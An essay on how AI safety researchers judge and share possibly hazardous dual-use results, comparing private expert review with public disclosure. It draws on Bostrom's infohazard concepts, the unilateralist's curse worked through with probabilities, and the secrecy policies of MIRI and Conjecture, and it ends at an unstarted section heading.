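# Private expert review or public disclosure: how to check the risk of dual-use AI safety research

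## The decision a researcher faces with a possibly dangerous result

Dual-use research produces results that can be used both to protect and to harm. In AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing harm, the term mostly refers to work that could make systems both safer and more powerful. A researcher who obtains such a result has to judge its risk before deciding what to release. They can show it in confidence to a few trusted people and ask how risky it is and who should see it (private expert review), or publish it as a paper, preprint or forum post for anyone to read and judge (public disclosure). They can also start with private review and widen the audience in steps.

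*Private alignment research sharing and coordination*, by the pseudonymous forum writer porby (2022), describes a hypothetical independent researcher who studies how AI models behave on inputs unlike their training data. The researcher accidentally discovers a training trick that makes a model generalise quickly, learning the rule behind its examples instead of memorising them. When properly aimed, the trick produces remarkably good results on tests of whether a model is helpful, honest and harmless. But it is also trivially easy to use in capabilities research, which tries to make AI systems more powerful for any purpose. On a home workstation, the researcher has trained a small, two-billion-parameter model that predicts text better than text-davinci-002, then one of OpenAI's commercial models.

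The researcher has no close working relationships in the field. Keeping the trick secret would forgo any help it could give other safety work, but telling the wrong person could bring dangerous AI much sooner. porby conceded that the premise is exaggerated and expected nearly all real cases like it to be far less dramatic. Those cases are, if anything, harder to judge, because a trick this strong is clearly worth worrying about even without a reviewer's opinion.

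### Harm from true information

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) gives the usual definition of an information hazard, which is a risk that arises from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Because potential spread counts, the hazard in porby's case began when the trick worked on the workstation, before anyone else had heard of it. Forum writers often shorten the term to "infohazard", or say "exfohazard" when the harm falls on people other than the one who knows.

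Some of Bostrom's subtypes affect what the researcher can safely say. A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or, here, the code and settings for the trick. An idea hazard can arise without specifics, because a general idea may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, and sometimes merely showing that something is possible leads others to replicate it. Even a request for advice therefore carries part of the hazard. A message reading "a small change in training lets a tiny model beat a commercial one" contains no code but might still be enough to start a search.

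*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) calls the unwanted help that safety work gives to capabilities research a capabilities externality. For example, a researcher trying to beat an existing model on a safety metric might produce a model that improves only on that metric, or one that also gains general capabilities, such as accuracy, reasoning and decision making on typical tasks. Those additional gains are the externality. The paper does not call them bad in themselves, since greater intelligence can help a system avoid failures as well as do damage, which makes the net effect on safety unclear.

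Their practical advice was to test a method on its safety goal, then test whether it also raises scores that track general capability, such as accuracy on the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet. At a minimum, the method should improve the balance between safety and capability, and cautious researchers should look for methods that leave general capability roughly unchanged. porby's researcher has in effect run both tests, and both scores went up. The trick therefore fails the cautious standard, but it's unclear whether it meets the minimum one, because tests of harmlessness and tests of text prediction have no common unit for comparing the gains.

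The forum post *Dual-Useness is a Ratio* treats the balance between progress in alignment (making AI systems do what their developers or users intend) and progress in capabilities as the right thing to argue about. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences between its outputs. The post counts this technique as both alignment and capabilities research, and criticises it for advancing alignment too little to justify how much it accelerates capabilities.

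Some recent writers use "dual use" to mean the deliberate misuse of alignment methods themselves. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns of such misuse but opposes halting alignment research, arguing in part that badly aligned models already hurt people. The danger in porby's case could come from a developer who means no harm and only wants a better product.

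### How harmful, how new, and for whom

Asking whether a result is "risky" combines three questions that take different knowledge to answer: how much harm it could do, whether others have it or soon will, and who ought to see it. A good engineer may be able to estimate the harm without knowing what companies are developing in private.

To judge the amount of harm, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether disclosure helps attackers more than defenders. The answer depends partly on what else an attacker needs. Some publications contain everything required for the harmful act, while others are useless without heavy investment and further expertise. It also depends on whether a good defence exists and how hard it would be to spread. The trick looks dangerous to disclose by these tests, because it runs on a workstation and nobody has an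 obvious patch for faster AI progress. But Shevlane and Dafoe built their framework for intentional misuse and only suggested, in an appendix, that it also applies to incautious use. They also left out the ordinary benefits of open science, and said their analysis should be one input to a decision about publishing.

Novelty matters because withholding a result does little good if attackers would get the knowledge anyway, either by discovering it independently or by learning it from other attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe called this consideration counterfactual possession. Publication therefore helps people most when they are skilled enough to apply the finding but not to make it. Shevlane and Dafoe rejected one version of the argument, that another research group will soon publish the same thing, because if every group reasons this way, every group publishes. They wanted researchers to ask "what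 decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" That seems right for setting a norm, but less obviously right for a researcher who knows that a rival is about to release a preprint with the same result.

Drawing attention to a potent idea can be risky even if the idea is already "known". Bostrom calls this an attention hazard, since an adversary with countless possible avenues gains from being told where to look. In another of porby's hypotheticals, a researcher wants to start an alignment project that draws on capability-relevant results from an obscure corner of the public literature, but worries that citing them will bring them to the notice of mainstream capabilities researchers. Bostrom also pointed out that heavy-handed silence can backfire, because someone who discovers an attempt at concealment may infer that the idea is valuable and work harder on it.

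Aird (2020), in *Information hazards*, calls these two matters "potency" and "counterfactual rarity" and proposes using them as a quick screen. The screen helps decide whether a piece of information deserves careful thought at all, because worrying about everything would be paralysing. The trick is easily potent enough to pass, but the researcher can only guess whether it is rare enough.

Even when the other answers are clear, a researcher still has to choose the audience. Shevlane and Dafoe noted that a researcher can release basic insights, detailed results, code, datasets, trained networks or easy-to-use tools, and that each helps different people. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) makes a similar distinction by analogy with medicine, where drug companies publish trial protocols and data on side effects but keep their synthesis routes private. One of its options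 is delayed release, in which researchers announce a result and its rationale immediately and release the materials later. That would be sensible for many safety results, but for porby's trick it might reveal the most dangerous part first, because the announcement is itself an idea hazard.

### Checking a risk and containing it

A researcher who tells no one about a possibly dangerous result contains it by limiting who has it, but does not find out how dangerous it is. porby observed that the policies circulating at the time were mainly about containment, and wanted a system that would also help people coordinate.

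In one of porby's hypotheticals, a finding is kept private with hardly any check of its risk. An employee of a large technology company finds an internal result with interesting implications for alignment. The company does not want to pursue it because it does not improve capabilities, but considers it risky to release because it could reveal future products. The employee makes some enquiries and then gives up. No one weighs the finding's value for safety against its danger to the public.

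Private expert review and public disclosure can both reveal whether a result is dangerous, but at different times. If a result is harmless, publishing it reveals this without doing damage. If it is harmful, people find out only when the harm occurs or when someone warns them after copies have already spread. In private review, experts try to work out the consequences before publication. This also exposes the information, but to fewer people, namely the reviewers and anyone they tell.

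The order matters because the researcher can publish a private result next month and can never recall a published one. Some simple arithmetic shows how much this is worth. Let *p* be the chance that the result is harmful, *H* the harm if it gets out, *q* the chance that reviewers recognise a harmful result and stop it, and *D* the cost of the delay when the result was harmless all along. Asking first is then better than publishing at once when

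*p* × *q* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *D*.

Suppose that the chance of harm is one in twenty and that the harm would be a hundred times as bad as the delay. If reviewers catch half of the harmful results, the left side is 2.5 and the right side is 0.95, so asking first is better. If they catch only one in ten, the left side falls to 0.5 and the delay is not worthwhile. Irreversibility alone therefore doesn't justify private review; the reviewers must also reply and catch enough of the harmful results. The calculation also leaves out leaks and false alarms, both of which weaken the case for asking first.

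Waiting can also do permanent damage. Hendrycks and Mazeika pointed to the early Internet protocols, which were designed without built-in security and still cause problems for users. They also cited a report for the US Department of Defense, which estimated that about three quarters of safety-critical decisions are made early in a system's development. A safety finding that stays private through that period may come out after the decisions it could have changed have been made. The delay *D* is then large, and later publication cannot make up for it.

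### Kosoy's call for a shared policy

AI safety researchers took up these questions piecemeal. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, stopped publishing by default in 2018, and in February 2019 OpenAI withheld the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse. But each organisation's policy was of little use to anyone outside it. On 21 September 2020, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy took up this problem in a post titled "Needed: AI infohazard policy", which is listed on *Information Hazards*, a topic page of the forum LessWrong.

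Kosoy asked which results researchers should publish and what they should do with the rest. She thought it unreasonable to expect each researcher to work this out alone, since it takes technical knowledge of AI and some understanding of how progress happens. Organisations might have internal rules, but as far as she knew they did not share or coordinate them, and policies that each look reasonable in isolation can together lead to a bad outcome for everyone.

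She wanted a policy that set out criteria for judging a result and good channels for seeking advice. She asked whether someone who found a dangerous-looking result should share it only with a small group, and which group, and whether anyone should run experiments in secret, and what kind. She also asked what precautions to take when testing new algorithms, such as restricting the data or computing power, and who should advise on them. She expected several tiers of precaution, matched to an algorithm's estimated potential. She offered no answers, saying that her goal was to foster debate.

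Some of the considerations she listed favour publication. Some results might be worth publishing even if they hasten powerful AI, because they improve the odds of a good outcome. As long as no single group is likely to reach safe AI on its own, progress is a collective effort and most results should be public. The case for secrecy grows stronger if one group comes close. Researchers should usually avoid starting work that they could not publish, although the implications sometimes become clear only later. The policy also had to cover extreme cases, however rare.

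One commenter doubted that anyone could write such rules in advance, since novel insights are hard to foresee. The commenter preferred to judge each result on its details after talking to a few senior people. Kosoy agreed that rules could not replace such judgement, but thought a rule of thumb could guide it. Researchers would keep a working list of the ingredients still missing for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly, and would grade a new result by how much it contributed to each.

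| What to grade | From less to more dangerous |
|---|---|
| Progress towards a missing ingredient | relevant but clearly insufficient; possibly sufficient; plausibly a full solution |
| How actionable it is | abstract idea; impractical method; practical method |
| How surprising it is | combination of ideas in the field; improvement on such an idea; application of an idea from outside; completely out of the blue |

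porby's trick is a practical method, and since the researcher stumbled on it, probably a surprising one. Its grade for progress depends on whether fast generalisation is one of the missing ingredients, and that is just what an outsider to capabilities research is badly placed to know. Kosoy saw a further problem: the list of missing ingredients might itself be an infohazard. Keeping it secret would protect it and would also make the guidelines much harder to debate and to spread. The scale gives only indirect help with novelty, on the assumption that others are slower to find surprising things, and it does not say who should see the result.

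Another commenter proposed a numerical test, treating alignment and capabilities as quantities that accumulate until one of them reaches an unknown threshold. A researcher would publish a result only if its ratio of alignment to capability is higher than that of all other future research. Kosoy accepted this test for a single result but objected that researchers produce many. If outside research yields one unit of alignment for every ten of capability, and a researcher's own good work raises the combined ratio to two in ten, then publishing a result worth one and a half in ten would lower the combined ratio. The researcher does better to withhold that result, even though its ratio is higher than that of outside research.

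The commenters also disagreed about who should help decide what to withhold. One thought it unwise for safety researchers to decide without input from the wider machine-learning community whose work was at issue. Kosoy replied that she wanted voluntary guidelines for her own research and that of like-minded colleagues, and that the wider AI community was exactly the group she wanted to withhold things from.

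Nearly two years later, Conjecture, an alignment company, thanked Kosoy among others for comments on its internal infohazard policy and said that very few posts had tried to turn the discussion into something organisations and individuals could follow. Five weeks after that, in September 2022, porby's post proposed a confidential hub where researchers could submit sensitive work, but porby found no enthusiastic volunteers to run it. In October 2024, another LessWrong user was still asking for a way for people who had come across the same potential infohazard to find each other without revealing it publicly.

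## The case for asking a few trusted researchers first

The main argument for private review applies even to careful, well-meaning researchers. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) considered situations in which several people all want only the common good, and any one of them can take some step alone. If each acts on their own judgement, someone will take the step too often, because the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic about it. They called this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated the item's value.

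Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could start a chain reaction and cause an explosion of unprecedented power. He assumed, correctly, that other scientists were doing similar experiments. At first he vowed to tell no one, and others may have done the same. When war broke out, he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat, though Bostrom and colleagues thought it might be too soon to call his decision a mistake. Rotblat never published anything, but telling a few people in confidence was enough to start the project. Keeping a review private therefore isn't enough to avoid the unilateralist's curse.

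### Twenty researchers with the same result

In the authors' model, *N* people each estimate the value of releasing something, and each releases it if their own estimate is positive. An estimate equals the true value plus a random error, which is as likely to be too high as too low. Suppose that release would do net harm, and that each person has a chance *p* of wrongly judging it worthwhile. The chance that at least one of them releases it is then

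1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

Nobody in the model is biased towards release. As a group grows, its average estimate tends to get closer to the true value, but its highest estimate tends to rise further above it, and the highest estimate determines whether the work is released. If the true value is one standard deviation of the error below zero, a group of four has about a 50% chance of release.

Suppose that 20 people hold the same harmful result and that each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If each decides alone, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Now suppose that each must first get approval from a majority of five reviewers, who have the same error rate and judge independently. A panel approves the result only if at least three of its members are wrong, which has a probability of about 0.12%. Over twenty separate panels, the chance that at least one approves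 is about 2%. Since the reviewers are as likely to err as the researchers, the whole improvement comes from requiring a majority, which prevents one person's mistake from leading to release.

The case for asking a few researchers also depends on them making different mistakes. Bostrom and colleagues expected a majority vote to reduce bias only if individual biases were at least partly independent. A commenter on the forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* pointed out that if most people take their opinion on a topic from one guru, their agreement looks like a consensus but adds nothing to the guru's judgement.

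A small change to the example shows roughly how much shared judgement can weaken a panel. Suppose there is some chance that all five members share a single judgement, perhaps because they have all read the same essay, and that otherwise they judge independently.

| Chance that a panel shares one judgement | Chance that a panel approves the harmful result | Chance that at least one of 20 panels approves |
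|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 2% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 11% |
| 20% | 1.1% | 20% |
| 50% | 2.6% | 40% |
| 100% | 5% | 64% |

Most of the benefit is gone once the five think alike half the time. The table still assumes that different panels make mistakes independently. If researchers and reviewers across the whole field make the same mistake, the chance of release is 5% with or without review, because nobody is there to correct it.

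A realistic worry is that the reviewers will think alike. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, pointed to the dispute over gain-of-function research on flu viruses, which gives viruses new abilities to study them. When challenged by critics, the researchers tended to rely on internal reviews and on reviewers whose priorities closely matched their own. A researcher who asks five trusted friends about a new training method may be doing much the same.

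Some people, like porby's researcher, have nobody to ask. Bostrom and colleagues showed that they can still weaken the unilateralist's curse by requiring a larger estimated benefit before acting. If the true values and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the best threshold is 0.54 when two people could act and 1 when four could. A simpler rule is to imagine a vote among everyone able to release the result, and to go ahead only if a majority would probably agree. Neither rule requires telling anyone else, which matters when the information itself is hazardous. But Bostrom and colleagues doubted that people could do the full calculation in practice, and it requires an estimate of how many others could act, which an isolated researcher will often lack.

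### When people should act alone anyway

Bostrom and colleagues raised an objection to their own advice. They wrote that it is not at all clear that the world would be better off if people had always followed it, since mavericks and dissidents started much of what people now regard as progress. Their example was Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most of his colleagues with access to the documents presumably thought leaking them was wrong, so if he had imagined a vote among them, he would have concluded that he should keep quiet.

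*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes this much further. It argues that conformity, loyalty and the punishment of dissenters already hold people back, and that a general rule of deference would slow progress even more. It adds that where caution is warranted, as with weapons technology, people already understand the danger, so anyone who wants to prevent a release should argue from the specific harm.

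Bostrom and colleagues suggested two reasons why history may seem to favor unilateral action. People may remember the unilateral acts that turned out well better than the ones that turned out badly. Earlier scholars may also have been so deferential that the unilateralist's curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independence. Modern science rewards originality and priority, so scientists today may have little excess deference for the curse to offset.

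Armstrong's reply to the paper seems more useful for deciding when to worry. He accepted the argument but thought institutions often catch individual errors later. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on to the next stage of testing, because later stages exist to find side effects. The curse matters most where society has no such safeguards. He listed small chances of extreme harm, poorly regulated areas, and new technologies, and thought future AI belonged to all three categories.

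AI publishing lacks the later stages of drug testing. In 2018, Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* described how AI researchers routinely posted papers first on a free repository without peer review. Under that practice, a paper gets outside review before release only if the researcher arranges it. The objection from history still has some force, but it counts much more against asking permission for ordinary work than against showing a few people a result that the researcher already suspects is dangerous.

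### MIRI's closed research

In November 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) went further than asking before publishing and announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific expected benefit to safety. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, explained the reasons in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018), which he wrote with other staff.

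One reason was that the uses of MIRI's results were very hard to predict. MIRI was trying to clear up basic confusions about what it means to aim a powerful AI system at a goal. Soares thought its insights might resemble interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers. Interval arithmetic protects against rounding errors but doesn't speed up anyone else's computations, and MIRI should spread insights like that as widely as possible. But its insights might be more like probability theory, which can't classify pictures of cats by itself but was central to the discovery of machine-learning methods that can. Soares found it very difficult to tell in advance which ideas a given insight would lead to, so he concluded that MIRI should be conservative and slow about releasing information, with delays that could be very long.

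He also thought that secrecy would help people think. MIRI's researchers shied away from ideas whose implications for capabilities they had not yet worked out. If they looked only for ideas that anyone could safely read, they had to "cut off the massive portion of the search space that is only probably safe". At MIRI's closed retreats, where everyone understood that nothing would leave the room, researchers reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely. They could discuss an idea with colleagues first and worry about publication afterwards.

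This argument is about doing research as well as containing it, and the evidence for it is researchers' own reports. But it does identify a drawback of openness that is missing from the previous section's comparison, since reviewers never see a result that nobody dares to think of.

Soares expected the delay itself to do little harm, because early, half-confused work was of little use to outsiders and explaining it took time away from research. If he was right, the case for waiting was strong. But he also expected privacy to have other, substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, to raise money, and to get useful feedback from visitors and from scientists elsewhere. The loss of feedback matters for private review, because an organisation that closes its work by default also loses touch with many of the people who could tell it that a result is dangerous,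 harmless, or wrong.

Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, told Axios that MIRI's step was useful if only because it would give the community data about the consequences. Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy*, Soares wrote that the non-public research he had been most excited about, the main programme behind the policy, had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. The programme had tried to find new foundations for AI that would be easier to align than today's machine learning. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work, and others moved on to different experiments.

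Soares was unsure whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the underlying theory. He did not list secrecy as a cause, although it could have contributed to poor execution. He did say that slow progress was part of the reason for giving up, which is disappointing because MIRI had expected secrecy to speed research up. But nobody knows how fast the same people would have progressed if they had worked in public. MIRI later repeated that the research had failed, and MIRI (2024) expected to prioritize policy and communications over research from then on.

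The secrecy also limited what anyone else could learn from the failure. The forum post *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* called the secrecy understandable, but complained that for some research areas nobody outside really knew what MIRI had tried, whether it had worked, or why. Clark's data turned out to be limited. Outsiders know that the programme ended and have Soares's list of possible reasons, but cannot check which is right.

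Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, described its secrecy from the inside in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*. By her account, researchers were not supposed to ask one another what they were working on, because a colleague on a secret project might then have to reveal that it existed. Instead, they were supposed to ask an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch. A reply from MIRI's side accepted that she was truthfully reporting her experiences as she remembered them.

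Taylor left MIRI before it announced its policy, so her account describes an earlier practice. If that practice continued, it would have undercut one of Soares's main reasons for the policy, that colleagues could share ideas freely with each other. One reader of her post thought it absurd to stop people who all took the danger seriously from talking to each other. Another replied that military and intelligence organisations routinely restrict information among trusted insiders, because each insider has a small chance of letting something slip.

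### Conjecture's rules for release

In 2022, Conjecture tried to turn that concern into a procedure with a policy covering only information that could speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. The policy explicitly excluded merely embarrassing information. Its examples included code or techniques for training networks faster, as well as the fact that Conjecture was using, or was even interested in, an already published technique, since revealing this would draw attention to the technique.

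Every project has one of three levels.

| Level | Who may know | What it takes to move the project to the next level |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | individuals on a written list | agreement of every project member and the coordinator |
| Private | listed groups, such as Conjecture and another alignment organisation | agreement of every project member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | anyone | – |

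When a project starts at Conjecture, its leader meets an "infohazard coordinator" to discuss what information the project covers, where that information already exists, who knows it and who should. They then assign the project a secrecy level. The coordinator has access to every secret and private project. Conjecture gave the role to Connor Leahy, who led the company, and named three successors in order. Anyone can ask to start a project in secret, and the coordinator has to justify a refusal. Any new technical or conceptual project that could conceivably advance capabilities should start in secret.

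At Conjecture, a member of a secret project who wants to share it with someone new must first consult the project leader and then the rest of the group. If anybody objects, the coordinator decides. The coordinator can also refuse to add someone whom everyone else supports. An employee who meets an outsider with a closely related idea at a conference must follow the same process, even if the two may never get another chance to talk. Conjecture intended this delay. Anyone who intentionally leaks a secret loses their job, including senior leaders.

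The decisive step in Conjecture's policy is moving a project from private to public. Every member of the project must agree, and they must then consult trusted people outside the company and get a strong majority of them to agree. The candidates Conjecture was considering included Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth, who all work on alignment. When Conjecture published the policy, it was still approaching candidates and inviting readers to suggest more, so the outside group, which is the most important check in the procedure, had no confirmed members.

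In principle, that outside vote is a good answer to the unilateralist's curse, but the four candidates were likely to share errors because they came from one small field, and Yudkowsky and Hubinger had both done research at MIRI. Requiring every project member to agree creates a different problem. Bostrom and colleagues pointed out that the curse also works in reverse when any one person can block a step, because the most pessimistic judgement then decides. If each of five project members has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a harmless result dangerous, at least one of them will hold it back about 23% of the time, rising to 40% with ten members. Conjecture knew that its policy leaned conservative and thought this right because a leak could be catastrophic, but a false alarm still keeps useful safety work from everyone else.

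### How large the circle should be

Conjecture justified the restrictions by calculating how likely a group is to keep secrets. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do is 74%. At 95% each it falls to 21%, and at 90% to 4%. The same calculation applies to smaller review groups, where the chance of a leak rises quickly as reviewers are added.

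| People who know | Each 99% reliable | Each 95% reliable | Each 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97% | 86% | 73% |
| 5 | 95% | 77% | 59% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% | 35% |
| 30 | 74% | 21% | 4% |

Adding reviewers therefore makes a panel's judgment more accurate but also makes a leak more likely. With the 5% error rate used earlier, three independent reviewers wrongly approve a harmful result about 0.7% of the time, and five about 0.1%. If each reviewer has a 95% chance of keeping the result confidential, going from three reviewers to five raises the chance of a leak from 14% to 23%. A researcher would need to be very confident in the reviewers' discretion before consulting more than three.

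In the example of the twenty researchers, if each consults a separate panel of five, a hundred more people learn the result. Even if each of them is 99% reliable, the chance that at least one leaks it is about 63%, almost the same as the chance of release if none of the researchers had consulted anyone. If all twenty consulted the same five people, the chance of a leak would be about 5%. That is a good argument for a common panel of the kind porby wanted, although the five people's shared blind spots would then affect every decision.

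These figures are probably too pessimistic for any single result. Conjecture's percentages were hypothetical, and they referred to keeping every secret the company had. Conjecture expected one secret to be easier to keep than hundreds, and a month of secrecy to be easier than ten years. A researcher who needs a quick opinion on one result has only one secret to protect, and only for a short time. Most leaks also reach fewer people than a publication does.

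Keeping secrets is also hard on people. Conjecture's staff were mostly young immigrants who socialised mainly with colleagues and spent much of that time talking about projects. The company thought stressed or isolated employees were more likely to let something slip. It considered adding a trusted person to a secret group purely for emotional support, who would know the project only in outline. Because people who refuse to talk often lose goodwill, it also hoped a written policy would let them keep a secret without losing standing among their colleagues. An outside reviewer who has agreed to stay silent needs the same protection.

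### Sharing beyond one organisation

Tamsin Leake, an alignment researcher, would keep nearly all ideas about AI among trusted alignment researchers. Far more people, with far more money, are trying to build powerful AI than to align it, so those building it are likely to make more use of anything published. Leake also argued that alignment researchers need other people's ideas less, if people who care about alignment tend to be better at working out what they need. Leake counted anything that helps capabilities more than alignment as harmful, however small the effect. But Leake admitted that no infrastructure existed for sharing such work privately and advised people to keep their ideas to themselves, which would leave most researchers with no review.

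Several people replied that Leake had overestimated how much a stray idea helps capabilities. Good ideas for improving AI systems are hard to come by, and researchers ignore most of those they hear because there are too many to test. Knowing which ideas work is more valuable, and that usually takes experiments. One commenter argued that if capabilities researchers outnumber safety researchers by more than ten to one and are equally able, moving every safety researcher to capabilities work would speed it up by less than 10%. If ending publication slowed safety research by half, that loss would far outweigh any benefit from secrecy.

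Another commenter objected that even a small amount of safety research can greatly help capabilities, citing reinforcement learning from human feedback, which had helped OpenAI turn a text predictor into a widely useful product. The first commenter doubted that example. But the arithmetic rests on averages, and porby's training trick would help capabilities far more than an average researcher's contribution. The replies make a strong case against treating every idea as a secret, but they give little reason not to ask someone about a result that looks exceptional.

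Soares proposed something between Leake's silence and open publication. He supported interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, and thought openness was helping the field grow. He thought it was not yet close to insights that would greatly advance capabilities. But if it succeeded, he expected it to stumble on such insights before it made AI safe, and he wanted researchers to take their work private by then. He favoured a network across organisations whose members would share freely with each other and promise not to use what they learned to advance capabilities. He acknowledged that this would slow research down, and thought it much more important for people working directly on capabilities to stop publishing.

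The main reply was that interpretability partly involves building tools, and tools improve because thousands of people use them, complain about them and make small repairs. The commenter would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner in exchange for tools that let anyone look inside their models. This seems right for software that many people need. The argument is weaker for a single insight that a few people can understand and check, and a closed network is also most useful for that kind of insight. The network would have to stay small, or divide its secrets among smaller groups, because Conjecture calculates that a hundred members who are each 99% likely to keep a secret would all keep it only 37% of the time.

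Private review also needs a rule for cases where a reviewer thinks the danger is imaginary. In *Don’t Share Information Exfohazardous on Others’ AI-Risk Models*, the forum writer Thane Ruthenis proposed that people should keep quiet about anything the person who told them considers dangerous, even if they find the worry ridiculous. Researchers disagree widely about how AI could cause disaster, and the correct view probably looks unconvincing to most of them. If everyone repeated whatever seemed harmless to them, either dangerous information would get out or people would stop confiding in anyone outside their own circle.

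Ruthenis added an escape clause to prevent one anxious person from silencing everyone else. People may talk about an idea if they already knew it, or if they later find it through their own research. With this clause, hearing a secret should not make anyone more likely to spread it. Ruthenis saw that the clause could fail, because a reviewer might half-consciously use the secret as a hint, rediscover the idea and believe they had found it independently.

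Under Ruthenis's clarified rule, someone who learns an idea from a person who considers it dangerous must keep it private until the time when they would otherwise have learned it. Ruthenis meant only the judgement of the person who shared the information to count. A commenter had asked whether, if Alice described her own research and Bob, who had nothing to do with it, thought it dangerous, the listener would have to defer to Bob. The commenter wrote that this would be a terrible policy, since some people think everything is dangerous.

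This promise is valuable to a researcher seeking advice because the reviewer's opinion can inform the decision without replacing it. The time limit is harder to apply because the best-qualified reviewers are often already working on something similar. They might have reached the same idea within weeks, and neither they nor the researcher can know exactly when that would have happened.

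## The case for publishing and letting everyone judge

A reviewer's promise of silence is useful only if the reviewer can judge the result. In *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes*, Beren Millidge (2023) doubted that any small group could judge results well. Millidge had worked at Conjecture and at first found the case for secrecy convincing, but after seeing it in practice, he came to think that people should treat ideas as infohazards only in exceptional circumstances.

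### Knowledge that no small group has

Beren argued that secrecy rests on a mistaken picture of science, in which a lone genius solves the problem and everyone else matters little. Individual contributions differ enormously, but one person very rarely solves a whole field. He expected alignment to need a deep understanding of how neural networks learn and generalise, extensive software for monitoring and testing them, and sensible regulation across many countries.

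People who favour secrecy often propose giving a group of trusted insiders access to all the research, so that they can assess it and build on it. Beren thought that requests for judgement would overwhelm such a group, and that most of the insights alignment needs would still come from outside it. Einstein was a patent clerk when he made his early discoveries, and he could not have made them if physics professors at a few elite universities had circulated all research privately among themselves. Similarly, if only the people who were already experts in 2012 had been able to read about later advances in machine learning, almost none of those who have since contributed to the field could have entered it.

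These examples are about closing an entire field. They are weak evidence against withholding one alarming result and publishing everything else, since Einstein could have managed without a single paper. Beren accepted this, writing that anyone who finds a completely new technique that makes training a hundred times faster should generally not share it.

For less obvious cases, he proposed that people should call an idea an infohazard only if they have strong evidence that it advances capabilities by more than the median paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference; that it works on real systems at scale; that the field does not already know it; and that it has no implications for safety. The last condition is hard to accept because it would exempt every dual-use result. porby's training trick, for example, raises safety scores as well as capabilities, so its discoverer could not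 call it hazardous however powerful it was. The condition about scale would also exempt an early step towards something dangerous that doesn't work yet. Beren's conditions seem more useful for screening out unfounded alarm than for deciding what to release.

### Claude Shannon and the weight of a few ideas

In December 2023, the forum user Noosphere89 posted a long extract from Beren's essay on LessWrong under the title *The problem with infohazards as a concept*. One commenter replied that the argument should be about ideas instead of people. Large numbers of people do most of the work in any field, but much of that work draws out the consequences of a few compact ideas, such as quantum mechanics. A small group can produce such an idea, and once it is public, others can develop it in many directions at once. Keeping it private might therefore delay a great deal of later work.

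Noosphere89 answered that putting a theory into practice matters at least as much as having the theory. People made steel long before anyone could explain why their methods worked, and deep learning advanced largely because people added data and computing power, while theory lagged behind.

Another commenter thought Einstein was the wrong test and proposed Claude Shannon, who founded the mathematical theory of information at Bell Labs in the 1940s. Before Shannon, engineers assumed that different kinds of messages needed different kinds of equipment. He showed that every channel has a single capacity, measured in bits, and can reliably carry any signal that contains less information than that. The commenter contrasted Shannon, who seems to have had no close competitors, with the inventors of the transistor, also at Bell Labs, who worried that a university laboratory would beat them to the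 patent.

Others doubted that Shannon had made so much difference, because Ralph Hartley had published a paper on the transmission of information in 1928. One sceptic thought engineers would soon have invented error-correcting codes, which let a receiver repair a damaged message, without Shannon, because digital computers were just making them practical. Shannon's defender replied that Richard Hamming, who invented the first efficient code, shared an office with Shannon, and that nobody had found one independently.

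The thread did not settle how often such ideas occur, but even the best case for Shannon raises a difficulty for private review. His defender said he was ahead because most people had not realised there was a problem to solve. A panel of the leading communications engineers of the day might have approved the theory for publication as a mathematical curiosity. Secrecy could in principle have contained the theory, but it's much less clear that reviewers would have known to ask for it.

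Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, liked Beren's essay but objected to the title that Noosphere89 had given the extract. He wrote that infohazards exist and that people have to weigh the costs and benefits of secrecy in each case. He added that this is hard, partly because they can judge badly for years without finding out. Beren claimed that alignment researchers keep too much secret. That may be true, but it would be a fault in how people use the concept, not in the concept itself. Noosphere89 largely agreed and changed the title to refer to the concept "as used by the LW community".

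### Finding out that a feared result is wrong or old

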